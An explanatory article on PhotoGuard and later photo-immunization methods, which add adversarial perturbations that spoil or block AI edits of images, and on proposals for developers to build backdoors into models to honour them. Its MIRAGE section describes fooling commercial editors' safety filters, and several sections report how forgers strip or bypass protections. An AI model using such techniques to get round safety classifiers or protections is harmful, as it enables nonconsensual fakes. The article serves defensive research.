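# PhotoGuard and the case for making AI developers protect photos from AI editing

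## What PhotoGuard does to a photo, and the harm it was built to prevent

PhotoGuard is a technique for making changes to a photo that are too small for people to notice but cause AI image editors to produce unrealistic results from it. Hadi Salman, Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry developed it at MIT in 2022 and 2023. Their 2023 paper, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, calls the procedure immunization. The owner of a photo immunizes it before posting it.

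The harm PhotoGuard was built to prevent takes little work. Somebody copies a photo from the internet, loads it into an off-the-shelf editor, marks the parts to keep (usually the faces) and types a description of a new scene around them. The PhotoGuard paper's running example starts with a photo of two men watching a tennis match. When a user keeps only their heads and prompts for two men in a wedding, the editor returns a wedding photo. That edit is harmless, but *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later protection method, uses the same operation to show a celebrity apparently under arrest.

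In *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, a July 2023 article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Salman gave graver examples: faked catastrophes that could move markets, such as an explosion at a landmark; personal photos altered for blackmail; and children bullied at school. MIT Technology Review's coverage of the tool that month added nonconsensual pornography, which Thorbecke's CNN article *‘It gave us some way to fight back’* (2023) named as the worst case for people whose pictures are on social media. PhotoGuard best fits the personal cases, where the fake is only worth making because it contains a particular person's face. It helps less against faked catastrophes, because a forger can generate an explosion from a text prompt alone, with no source photo for anyone to immunize.

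PhotoGuard began with a television interview on 25 October 2022, when Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, appeared on *The Daily Show* to talk about the company's image generator, DALL-E 2. The host, Trevor Noah, imagined someone using it to make a picture of a politician caught doing something wrong, after which every politician could dismiss real pictures as fakes. He asked whether OpenAI could prevent that at all. According to the transcript in Prompt Hunt Newsletter's *Look Mom, Generative AI is on Television!* (2022), Murati answered that she did not "feel very comfortable around the mitigations on misinformation". She said OpenAI had removed data from the training set so that DALL-E could not draw public figures, and that it filtered prompts for violence and hate.

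Guardrails like these apply only to one company's service, so they don't restrict someone running Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), on their own computer. The MIT group's approach was to change the photo. Students built a prototype over a weekend, and Salman and colleagues opened a public code repository on 3 November. Their demonstration used a picture of Noah with the *Daily Show* comedian Michael Kosta. Mądry described the program as a proof of concept, not a product, in Gizmodo's *Who Is Working to End the Threat of AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2022). The paper followed in February 2023, and Salman and colleagues presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The team still advised people at that point not to rely on PhotoGuard for their own photos, according to VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL unveils PhotoGuard,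 an AI defense against unauthorized image manipulation* (2023).

### Making fakes costlier

Salman and colleagues concede that nobody can stop malicious image editing altogether, since a person with Photoshop and some patience can fake a photo without any AI. But the new models let people make fakes without specialized skills or expensive equipment, so the researchers aimed to make malicious edits harder. Emily Wenger, a researcher who has built tools against facial recognition, defended that goal to MIT Technology Review, arguing that the harder a fake is to make, the fewer people will bother or manage to make it.

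How much this helps depends on the attacker. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate and has a free app and ten minutes may well give up when the app returns garbage. A professional blackmailer may not, and may already have the Photoshop skills to do without the app. The paper doesn't measure how much time or money the attacker loses, or how many attempts fail. Its experiments measure something related but different, which is how much the edited picture differs from the one the attacker would otherwise have got.

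PhotoGuard alters a photo to try to prevent AI edits, while other methods try to identify fakes. Deepfake detectors look for inconsistent facial expressions or artifacts left by editing, but the paper notes that no single method is foolproof. With watermarking, the developer of a generator embeds a hidden signal in its output so that others can later identify it as machine-made. Both methods apply only once a fake exists, when it may already be circulating. Salman told MIT EECS that by the time anyone exposes the deception, the reputational, emotional or financial damage has often happened. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, agreed that prevention has the advantage here.

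The argument seems strongest for the personal harms. Quickly adding a warning label to a fake image of an explosion would do a fair amount of good, because the harm comes from people believing it. But the target of a pornographic fake may suffer just as much even when everyone knows it is fake. Still, Salman told VentureBeat that PhotoGuard complements detection and watermarking.

### How the editor works

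PhotoGuard exploits the way a particular kind of image generator handles a photo, so the mechanism needs a short explanation. A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. To train one, developers take real images and add random noise to them in stages. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the image after $t$ stages, the next stage is

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = a_t\mathbf{x}_t + b_t\varepsilon_t,$$

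where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mixture. After enough stages nothing recognizable remains. Developers train a neural network to look at a noisy image and predict the noise that went into it. Running the process backwards then produces new pictures: start from pure noise, subtract what the network predicts, and repeat. A text prompt, converted into numbers, steers every step.

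Doing this on full-size images is slow, so a latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed numerical version of the image called its latent representation. An encoder produces this representation, the model adds and removes noise in it, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Salman and colleagues concentrated on latent diffusion models because all the popular open models of the time were of this type.

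To edit a photo, the model starts from a noised version of the photo's latent representation instead of pure noise, so that something of the original carries over. To edit only part of the photo, which researchers call inpainting, the user supplies a mask marking the editable region, and the model leaves the rest unchanged. The denoising network works from the encoder's output and never handles the photo's pixels directly.

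That makes the encoder an obvious place to interfere, and machine learning researchers already had a way to do it, the adversarial perturbation. This is a change to an image's pixels, too small for people to notice, computed to make a model misread the image. In the classic case, the model is a classifier, which assigns labels to pictures. The attacker picks a wrong label, calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would push the classifier toward that label, and adjusts all the pixels accordingly. The attacker then repeats the calculation on the altered image, trimming any change that exceeds a fixed limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its pixel changes mostly cancel out, while the computed changes all push the classifier toward the chosen label.

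Security researchers usually study such perturbations as a threat. With PhotoGuard, the person protecting a photo uses them to attack the editing model. Other groups had tried similar defenses in 2020 against generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators. Diffusion models made the problem more pressing because they produce better images and take instructions in plain language.

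### Two ways to spoil an edit

The simpler method, which the paper calls the encoder attack, makes the encoder treat the photo as though it were some other image, for instance a plain gray one. It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - \mathbf{z}_{\text{targ}}\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the photo, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $\mathbf{z}_{\text{targ}}$ is the latent representation of the gray image. The expression inside the bars is the difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered photo and the gray image, which the attack makes as small as it can. The condition under "min" limits how visible the alteration is by preventing any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$.

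Salman and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 16/255 and took 200 steps of 2/255 each. Digital photos usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so each number can change by at most 16, or about 6 percent of the range. The team chose this limit as large enough to disrupt the model and, in their judgment, small enough to go unnoticed. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds the same pattern to every photo and uses a lower limit, 10/255, to reduce visible artifacts.

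The encoder attack leaves the editor little of the photo to work from, so the results tend to be unrealistic or unrelated to the original. But the attack doesn't change the text prompt. When a user asks for the wedding, the editor still turns the protected tennis photo into a picture of two men in wedding suits, with visual flaws that show it was edited. Salman told Gizmodo in 2022 that PhotoGuard needed only a few seconds per photo.

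The diffusion attack goes after the prompt as well. It treats the entire editor, from encoder to decoder, as one function $f$ and searches for a perturbation that drives the finished picture toward a chosen target:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|f(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - \mathbf{x}_{\text{targ}}\right\|_2^2 .$$

The target $\mathbf{x}_{\text{targ}}$ is now an image, such as a gray rectangle or random noise, and the comparison takes place at the end of the process, after the prompt has had its effect. In the paper's example, the wedding suits disappear entirely. In a demonstration Salman gave CNN, an AI tool convincingly edited a selfie of him and Noah to put them in suits and ties. The same edit to the immunized selfie, Thorbecke reported, produced their heads floating on an array of gray pixels.

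The second method takes much more computing power. To find out how each pixel influences the final picture, the computer has to trace the calculation backwards through every denoising step while keeping the intermediate results in memory. This required more memory than the 40 gigabytes on the largest processor the team used, an Nvidia A100. The team instead traced back through only a few of the steps and found that the perturbations still worked.

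Even with that shortcut, the diffusion attack needs far more time and memory than the encoder attack. Lee and colleagues timed both at 100 steps per image. The encoder attack took 8 seconds and used 6.5 gigabytes of graphics memory. The diffusion attack took 212 seconds and used 30.8 gigabytes, which is more than most home computers have. Without a graphics processor, the encoder attack took about 5 minutes and the diffusion attack about 45. Someone with a laptop could plausibly protect a few hundred holiday photos with the encoder attack in a day or so, but would probably not attempt it with the diffusion attack.

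### The paper's test

Salman and colleagues tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. A diffusion model's output depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its starting noise, and some seeds give poor pictures whatever the photo. So for each photo and prompt, they searched for a seed that produced a realistic edit of the unprotected photo, then reused it on the immunized version so that any change in the result came from the immunization.

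The researchers made 60 edits using a variety of images and prompts, and compared edits of the protected photos with edits of the unprotected originals. As a baseline, they also tested photos with random noise of the same strength in place of PhotoGuard's protection.

| Protection | FID (higher = more different) | SSIM (lower = more different) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
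| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. A pretrained neural network converts each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two collections are in their average features and in how those features vary together. Identical collections score 0. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two individual images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure, and a perfect match scores 1.

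Both measures rank the protections in the same order, and both attacks score far enough from random noise to show that the computed perturbations do something noise does not. The absolute numbers are less reliable. The paper describes the edits under random noise as almost identical to the unprotected ones, yet their FID is 82.57, far from zero. This is probably partly because researchers normally compute FID over thousands of images, and with only 60 it comes out high even for similar collections. The SSIM of 0.75 suggests that random noise also changes the edits somewhat. It therefore makes more sense to compare each attack with the noise baseline than with zero.

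It is less certain that the diffusion attack works better than the encoder attack. When Lee and colleagues ran both on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 500 generated images, the average SSIM was nearly identical, at 0.386 for the encoder attack and 0.382 for the diffusion attack. Some other measures favored the encoder attack, which needs less computing power. The type of edit may matter, since Salman and colleagues recommend the diffusion attack in their code notes "especially against image inpainting". The encoder attack may do well because the encoder is more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than the denoising network that follows it. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which describes another protection method, attributes that finding to earlier work on a system called Diff-Protect.

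A larger problem is that a victim would care whether people believe the edited photo, and FID and SSIM don't measure that. They measure how much an edit of a protected photo differs from the edit of the unprotected one. If the editor returned a different but perfectly convincing wedding, with other guests and another room, SSIM would fall, but the fake would be just as useful to the forger. The paper's sample pictures do look broken, which is some evidence, though only from samples, that this is not what usually happens.

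The fixed seed creates a similar problem. It isolates the effect of the immunization, which is good experimental practice, but it also means that the researchers picked each seed for the unprotected photo. A real forger with a protected photo would try one seed after another and keep the best picture. Counting the tries needed to get an acceptable fake would have directly measured the effort that the project set out to increase.

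Some tests measure more directly whether forgers get the edits they ask for. Salman and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and found that edits matched their prompts less well after the diffusion attack. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test on masked edits, giving each protection method the same computing time. When the forger used the same mask that PhotoGuard had used to protect the photo, the CLIP score fell from 30.15 to 27.89. The score from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences that rates both picture quality and fidelity to the prompt, fell from −1.365 to −1.537. Both scores fell, as they should if the protection works, but neither can be converted into the share of fakes that failed.

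Choi and colleagues also had human raters compare 2,100 pairs of edited pictures. Each pair came from the same photo, with one copy protected by DiffusionGuard before editing and the other by PhotoGuard, and the raters chose the better edit or called a tie. They more often preferred the edit of the PhotoGuard copy, so DiffusionGuard ranked as the stronger protection. The researchers did not ask the raters to compare edits of protected and unprotected photos, or to say whether either picture would have fooled them.

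## Why an invisible change to a photo is not enough by itself

Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard under favorable conditions. Their simulated forger put the protected photo into the editor without further changes, and the editor ran the same model they had used to compute the perturbation. A real forger might crop the photo first, use another model, or wait a year for a better one. The paper discusses two limits of the method, and Salman and colleagues expected better engineering to fix only one of them.

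Ordinary changes to a photo, such as cropping, rotating or filtering, can weaken the perturbation by altering the pixel values it relies on. Salman and colleagues thought this limit was fixable. Researchers had spent years developing adversarial perturbations that survive such changes, often by computing them on many randomly altered copies of an image, and the team expected that work to carry over. By July 2023 they were adding sturdier perturbations to PhotoGuard, according to VentureBeat.

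PhotoGuard's creators did not expect engineering to solve the problem of perturbations failing on later models. A perturbation computed against one model sometimes works on another, and researchers call the degree to which it does transferability. The paper says that one could hope to rely on this, but adds that "no perturbation will be perfectly transferable".

A photo's owner can prepare for cropping by testing whether the protection survives it, but can't run that test on a model that a company will train in 2030. Salman and colleagues therefore turned to policy and asked developers to make each new model keep responding to the old perturbations.

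### What survives ordinary processing

In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection a forger can remove. They protected 80 photos with each of several methods, applied seven removal techniques, from ordinary JPEG compression to purpose-built AI tools, and edited the results with Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each photo, they counted only the result least favorable to the protection, as though the forger had tried all seven techniques and kept the best result.

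PhotoGuard's encoder attack had an FID of 202.0 before processing and 92.2 after it, so it kept 45.6 percent of its effect. Three other earlier methods kept between 38.5 and 48.4 percent. The protection looks weaker in the sample pictures than those percentages suggest, because after processing, edits of photos with these earlier protections often look nearly identical to edits of the unprotected originals.

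Kim and colleagues traced the weakness to the kind of detail the perturbations add. Earlier methods put much of their change into fine grain, more of it than natural photos contain. People don't notice the grain, but it stands out in a mathematical analysis of the image, and compression and noise removal tend to discard it. BlurGuard divides the photo into regions, such as a face and the grass behind it, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each. It then searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

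$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left( L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{freq}} \right).$$

The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the quantity that PhotoGuard's encoder attack minimizes. The term $L_{\text{freq}}$ is the largest gap between the altered photo and the original at any level of detail, from coarse shapes to fine grain. The team set $\lambda$, the weight on that gap, to 10.

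BlurGuard kept 92.9 percent of its effect after processing, with its score falling from 116.2 to 107.9. That percentage overstates its advantage over PhotoGuard, because BlurGuard started from a much lower score. It does about 17 percent better than PhotoGuard when a forger processes the photo first, but a good deal worse when the forger puts the photo straight into the editor. A teenager with a free app probably wouldn't process the photo first, so it isn't obvious that BlurGuard would protect a schoolchild better.

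The gain was larger for edits that keep a person's face and replace the surroundings, as in the wedding example. On these edits, BlurGuard scored 162.9 after processing and PhotoGuard scored 131.9. BlurGuard also changed the look of the 80 test photos less. Its SSIM to the originals was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for PhotoGuard.

These results partly support the authors' optimism about engineering. Kim and colleagues recovered some of the lost protection, taking about 31 seconds per photo on a data-center processor. But they point out that a perturbation cannot adapt to removal tools that appear after the owner has posted the photo. They tested seven techniques, and protection that survives all of them may fail against an eighth. The processing problem is therefore partly a problem about the future, and the two are less separate than the paper suggests.

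Protections for art have fared no better. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that low-effort processing with off-the-shelf tools defeated three programs meant to stop AI models from copying an artist's style.

### One alteration against every later model

The case against a purely technical fix comes from facial recognition. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for altering photos before posting them. Facial recognition companies build their systems with photos collected from the web. The tools' makers hoped that a system built on altered photos would learn misleading features for a person's face and so fail to recognize that person in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera.

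Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, the user alters some photos and posts them, and the company collects them. The user has to choose an alteration before posting, so it must fool every system the company might use later. The company can switch methods whenever a better one appears, and can use any photo it has ever collected. If it discovers in 2025 how to resist the alterations people used in 2021, it can go back to the 2021 photos and ignore everything newer, since faces change slowly enough for old pictures to stay useful.

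To test how long perturbations keep working, the researchers computed some against four leading image classifiers of 2015. The perturbations worked well on models from the same period but hardly at all on later ones. The face tools also became outdated quickly. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, made one recognition model misidentify the user every time, but it failed against MagFace, a model released a month earlier. Switching to the update did little for people who had already used the original. When half of a user's photos carried the old alteration and half the new one, the model that the update had fooled every time misidentified the user only 6 percent of the time.

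A company that knows about the tools can defeat them right away. Fawkes and LowKey initially raised the error rate of a standard facial recognition system to between 55 and 77 percent, compared with 8 percent for unprotected users. After the researchers trained the system on examples of altered faces, it recognized protected users as well as anyone else.

This paper argues that protecting photos this way is not an "arms race", because both sides in an arms race can keep adapting, and a user can't change a photo that somebody has already copied. Gizmodo incorrectly reported that the paper foresees one.

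Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the paper and a professor at ETH Zurich, applied the argument to PhotoGuard in 2022, writing on Twitter that the owner of a photo essentially gets one try to fool all future deepfake attempts. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Gizmodo that people would possibly, "if not likely", find a way around the defense on any particular image, and that "once it's out there, you can't take it back."

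The analogy isn't exact, because a facial recognition company wants to defeat Fawkes, whereas the developer of an image editor usually has no such motive. But waiting for a new model can still work even if its developer isn't trying to defeat the protection. The new model may have a different encoder, trained in a different way, and be unaffected by a pattern that somebody computed against the old one. The owner can replace the photo on their own profile with a newly protected version, but the copies on other people's computers keep the old protection.

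Mądry seems to have agreed with this diagnosis, since he told Gizmodo that companies would have to make sure the noise still worked on their later models. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need laws restricting facial recognition, while Salman and colleagues thought developers could remove the asymmetry by cooperating.

Ben Zhao, one of the creators of Fawkes, questioned whether PhotoGuard would work on other models at all. Kim and colleagues have since tested this in part. They computed perturbations against Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tried them, after processing, on two newer open-weight models with a substantially different design. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, PhotoGuard did nearly as well as when the team targeted that model directly (an FID of 112.6, compared with 121.6). It did worse on FLUX.1-dev, where the edits of protected and unprotected photos had an SSIM of 0.80,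 compared with 0.68 when the team targeted FLUX directly. PhotoGuard's protection therefore seems to transfer unevenly between open models, which is better than one would expect from the facial recognition results.

Kim and colleagues also tested their perturbations on SimSwap, a program that puts one person's face on another's body, and described BlurGuard's performance as strong. But the swaps made from protected and unprotected photos were almost identical, with an SSIM of 0.98, so someone making a pornographic fake would hardly notice the protection.

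Valeriia Cherepanova, LowKey's lead author, raised the problem of photos that are already online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had found that posting a single unaltered picture could sharply reduce a user's protection from facial recognition. The problem is simpler for image editing, because a forger needs only one photo and can pick an unprotected one. Developers can't fix this by training their models to respond to perturbations, since old photos don't contain any. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for stolen unprotected copies, and suggest research into ways to keep unverified users out of editing models altogether.

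### Making commercial editors refuse the photo

The hardest test of transferability is a commercial editor. PhotoGuard needs a model's parameters to compute a perturbation, and OpenAI, Google and xAI don't release their editors' parameters. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore computed PhotoGuard and similar protections against a recent open-weight editor, FLUX-Klein-4B, and tested the protected photos on the three companies' editors. The protections spoiled edits on the open model but seldom on the commercial ones.

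MIRAGE, the team's own method, targets the safety filter that commercial editors first run on an uploaded photo, instead of the image generator. The filter is a classifier that detects prohibited material. MIRAGE alters the photo so that the filter wrongly flags it and the editor refuses the request, whatever the prompt. The filters are also secret, so the researchers computed each perturbation against eight public image-analysis models, expecting that a change that misleads all eight would probably mislead an unknown filter. They argue that this is easier than fooling an unknown generator, because different companies' filters detect much the same things, while their generators vary widely in design.

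The test used 148 photos, 48 of them high-resolution pictures of people, and the same pixel limit as PhotoGuard. The table shows the share of photos that each method protected. One of the methods, TDAE, was designed to transfer between models.

| Method | OpenAI GPT-Image | Google Gemini | xAI Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
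| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

For MIRAGE, a photo counted as protected if the editor refused to edit it. The earlier methods aim to spoil the result instead, so an AI judge decided whether each edit had failed. Some of those edits might have failed on an unprotected photo too, in which case the earlier methods did less than the table shows. Refusals are also a more useful measure than changes in FID or SSIM, because the forger gets no edited picture.

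Most ordinary processing had little effect on refusals. On the 48 pictures of people, all three editors refused every MIRAGE photo, even after compression, resizing or a simulated screenshot. Among ordinary changes, refusals fell most after a square crop, like those social media sites use for previews, combined with some sharpening and a contrast adjustment. GPT-Image then refused 73 percent of the photos, Grok 75 percent and Gemini 77 percent.

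Forgers who could run their own AI models did much better. One approach cut refusals to between 56 and 78 percent, depending on the editor, and the most effective cut them to between 6 and 11 percent. Some of the pictures that got past the filter this way came out badly distorted, especially those from GPT-Image. A forger who edits the photo with an open-weight model on their own computer may not face a filter at all. Nasery and colleagues tried adding a PhotoGuard-style perturbation to cover that case. Their early examples look promising, but the photo's owner has to guess which model the forger will use.

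MIRAGE also takes 15 minutes on a data-center processor to protect one photo of about a million pixels. Higher limits on how much each pixel can change leave visible artifacts, but halving the limit to 8/255 cut the refusal rate to 90 percent on GPT-Image, 77 percent on Grok and 75 percent on Gemini.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence that people can get real protection without developers' cooperation. In June 2026, someone with the right hardware could make three leading commercial editors refuse to edit a photo most of the time.

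It's less clear how long such protection can last. Nasery and colleagues warn that companies can change their filters without telling anyone, and their own success rate on Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June. They expect the filters to stay strict, because a harmful image hurts a company far more than an unnecessary refusal. That is plausible, but MIRAGE depends on the filters mistaking an altered photo for prohibited material, and a filter can be strict without making that mistake. Nobody has yet tracked MIRAGE photos through a series of filter updates, so what follows is inference. A filter that could distinguish prohibited material from an altered holiday photo would block more of what companies want to block and annoy fewer customers, so companies have commercial reasons to build one even if they have never heard of MIRAGE. If a company switched to such a filter,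 every photo protected against the old one could become editable on its service.

The method might also backfire on the owner. Social networks screen uploads for prohibited material too, so a photo altered to trigger an editor's filter could also trigger a network's filter and be blocked when its owner tries to share it. Nasery and colleagues tested the method on editors but did not test it on social networks.

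If this reasoning is right, MIRAGE still depends on developers, though in a different way from PhotoGuard. It works today without any action from them, but they can end the protection by improving their filters. To preserve it, they would have to deliberately keep refusing photos that carry the old perturbations, which is close to what Salman and colleagues asked of them.

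## What the authors ask developers to do, and whether it works

Salman and colleagues want each company that builds an image editor to run an immunization API, a service that takes a photo and returns a version protected against that company's models. Individuals and platforms that host photos could both use it. The company would also guarantee forward compatibility, meaning that a photo immunized today would stay protected against its later models.

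To keep that guarantee, the company would build the existing perturbations into each new model as backdoors. A backdoor is a response that a model learns to give when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Security researchers mostly worry about backdoors added by outsiders, but here the developer would add one itself, with the old perturbation as the trigger and a spoiled edit as the response.

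Developers don't need a backdoor for models that have already been released. The parameters of these models no longer change, so the developer can compute a perturbation directly against them, as PhotoGuard does with Stable Diffusion. One perturbation can also protect a photo against several models. The method in *VETO* (2026) protects against two editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-EDIT, by combining the pixel changes that would disrupt each.

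### One photo and two versions of an editor

Suppose a woman wants to post a holiday photo in 2027, when a developer's current editor is version 1. She sends the photo $\mathbf{x}$ through the API, which computes a perturbation $\delta$ that makes version 1 encode the photo as if it were a plain gray image. She posts $\mathbf{x}+\delta$, and somebody saves a copy.

In 2028 the developer trains version 2, which has a new encoder $\mathcal{E}_2$. Without special training, this encoder may well process the saved copy correctly, which would remove the protection. So the developer includes protected photos in the training data and adjusts the encoder until it maps them to the encoding of a gray image, $\mathcal{E}_2(\mathbf{x}+\delta) \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{targ}}$, while still encoding ordinary photos normally. The saved copy is then protected against both versions without the woman having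 to do anything.

If she posts another photo in 2028, its perturbation must also work on version 1, because forgers may still have that version. Version 3 will have to respond to the perturbations from both years, so the developer's obligations grow with every release.

Salman and colleagues describe the planting step in one sentence and give no training procedure, so this is only the most natural way to carry it out. It is difficult because PhotoGuard computes a different perturbation for every photo. A developer could store every photo its API protected and train on all of them, but it would then hold an archive of the pictures people were most worried about. Otherwise it has to train on a sample and hope that the model learns what the perturbations have in common.

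### Who has a reason to do it

Salman and colleagues reply to the objection from facial recognition that, under their proposal, the developer who makes the perturbation also trains the model it must affect. They call this an "incentive alignment" that most uses of adversarial perturbations lack. If the developer cooperates, the photo's owner no longer has to guess how a future model will work.

This answers the objection for that developer's own models. But it shows only that a developer can keep old photos protected, not that it wants to. The developer's customers are the people who edit photos, and the woman in the example may never have used the editor. The developer would pay for the API and the extra training, and would get the complaints when an edit failed. In return, it would mostly get a better reputation and less legal trouble, and the value of those depends on what the press and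 lawmakers do.

The authors seem to want more than voluntary cooperation, since the paper says that policy should "encourage—or compel" developers, users and hosting platforms to collaborate. Salman was more direct, telling MIT EECS that policymakers should consider regulations that make companies protect user data from AI manipulation. He also wanted the companies themselves to invest in engineering robust immunizations.

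Mądry told Gizmodo in 2022 that every company developing diffusion models should provide immunization, and that the team hoped to approach some of the major ones. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that tech companies could protect photos more effectively by immunizing them automatically when people upload them. That would protect people who have never heard of PhotoGuard, such as schoolchildren, and it seems much more realistic than expecting people to immunize every picture themselves before posting it.

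Florian Tramèr, who had criticized PhotoGuard on Twitter in 2022, responded more favorably to the paper. He told MIT EECS that developers have strong incentives to protect photos from AI editing, and that the law might one day require it. He still called robust protection "a hard open problem", since photos protected today would have to withstand forgers using later, better models. In August 2026, the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* described photo immunization as still largely at the laboratory stage.

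### GuardDoor, a test with a cooperating developer

In *GuardDoor*, Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025) tested what a developer could achieve by changing the model as well as the photo. They based their trigger on the faint, fine-grained noise that appears when a latent diffusion model's encoder compresses a photo and its decoder rebuilds it, rather than on PhotoGuard's perturbations. People don't notice this noise, and it differs from photo to photo.

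Giving each photo a different trigger matters for security. If every photo carried the same one, a forger could send their own picture to the API, compare the original with the protected version to find the pattern, and remove it from other people's photos.

In GuardDoor, protecting a photo $\mathbf{x}$ just means passing it once through a frozen copy of the original encoder and decoder, written $h_\phi$. The developer then retrains the editor's encoder $f_\theta$ to solve

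$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\psi(f_\theta(\mathbf{x})), \mathbf{x}\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(h_\phi(\mathbf{x})), f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures distance, $g_\psi$ is the decoder, which stays unchanged, and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{tar}}$ is a black image. The left-hand term keeps the editor working on ordinary photos by requiring that the decoder can still rebuild them. The right-hand term is the backdoor, which trains the encoder to treat protected photos as black images. The team set $\alpha$, the weight on the backdoor, to 0.5.

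Zeng and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 3,600 images, half of them celebrity photos and half paintings, and tested it on 400 others. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare edits of protected and unprotected copies and score the protection from 0 to 10, based on how badly the edits of the protected copies came out. They gave it examples that people had rated 3, 5 and 7 to anchor the scale. For comparison, they ran PhotoGuard's encoder attack on the same 400 images.

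| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard | GuardDoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.575 | 9.975 |
| Added noise | 5.426 | 9.597 |
| AI upscaling | 4.860 | 9.191 |
| DiffPure (rebuilds the photo with a diffusion model) | 4.546 | 9.048 |
| JPEG compression | 4.471 | 8.207 |
| IMPRESS (purpose-built removal tool) | 4.132 | 7.177 |

GuardDoor's worst score is higher than PhotoGuard's best, a large gain from developers' cooperation. The 400 test images were new to the model, so the encoder had learned to recognize the noise in general rather than just memorizing particular photos. The result was weaker on portraits from a different collection, where GuardDoor scored 9.912 without processing but 6.290 after IMPRESS. Portraits are the photos that most need protecting, so 6.290 may be the more useful number.

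GuardDoor is also much faster, because it doesn't have to search for a perturbation. It took 0.031 seconds per photo, compared with 11.827 for PhotoGuard. At those speeds, one processor would need about 9 hours to protect a million uploads with GuardDoor and about 137 days with PhotoGuard, which matters for Mądry's idea of protecting uploads automatically.

The retraining seems to have done little harm to normal use. For unprotected images, the SSIM between the original and the model's reconstruction fell from 0.548 to 0.532. The SSIM between reconstructions from before and after retraining was 0.935. These figures measure how faithfully the model reproduces an image, but a customer would care more about whether edits still follow the prompt.

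Zeng and colleagues worked only with Stable Diffusion 2.1, so they didn't test forward compatibility, the main thing the PhotoGuard authors asked for. It may be achievable, because a developer could keep the frozen copy $h_\phi$ and use it to train every later encoder to react to the same noise. But this would need to be tested on a model with a substantially different design, and with photos protected years earlier.

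They also left masked edits, the kind in the wedding example, to future work, and they did not test what happens when someone downloads the model and retrains it.

### Models that users retrain

Retraining is already common among people who want pictures of a particular person. With a technique called DreamBooth, a user can retrain a model on a few photos of someone and then generate pictures of that person in any scene. *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) counters this with backdoors. The developer collects the photos that people want protected and trains the model on them before releasing it. If a user later retrains the model on those photos, its pictures carry a warning mark, show only an empty background, or replace the person with something else (Superman, in one example).

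PersGuard doesn't alter the photos, so unlike PhotoGuard it can protect pictures that have been online for years. But the owner has to give them to the developer before the model is released. Most of the experiments also assume that the developer knows exactly which photos and which wording the forger will use, and the simulated forger doesn't try to remove the backdoor.

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, came closer than GuardDoor to the original proposal, because they used the perturbation of an existing protection tool, Mist, to build a backdoor into Stable Diffusion 2.1. They limited the change to each pixel to 2/255, an eighth of PhotoGuard's limit, and measured protection with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look (higher means more different). Edits of protected and unprotected paintings differed by 0.225 on the ordinary model and by 0.751 on the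 model with the backdoor. A developer's cooperation can apparently make a very faint perturbation much more effective.

The simulated forger then took 73 Monet paintings, made protected copies with the public tool, and retrained the encoder to treat each copy like its original. One pass through the paintings cut the score from 0.751 to 0.121. This was lower than the score on the ordinary model, so the forger's editor handled protected pictures better than it would have if the developer had planted nothing.

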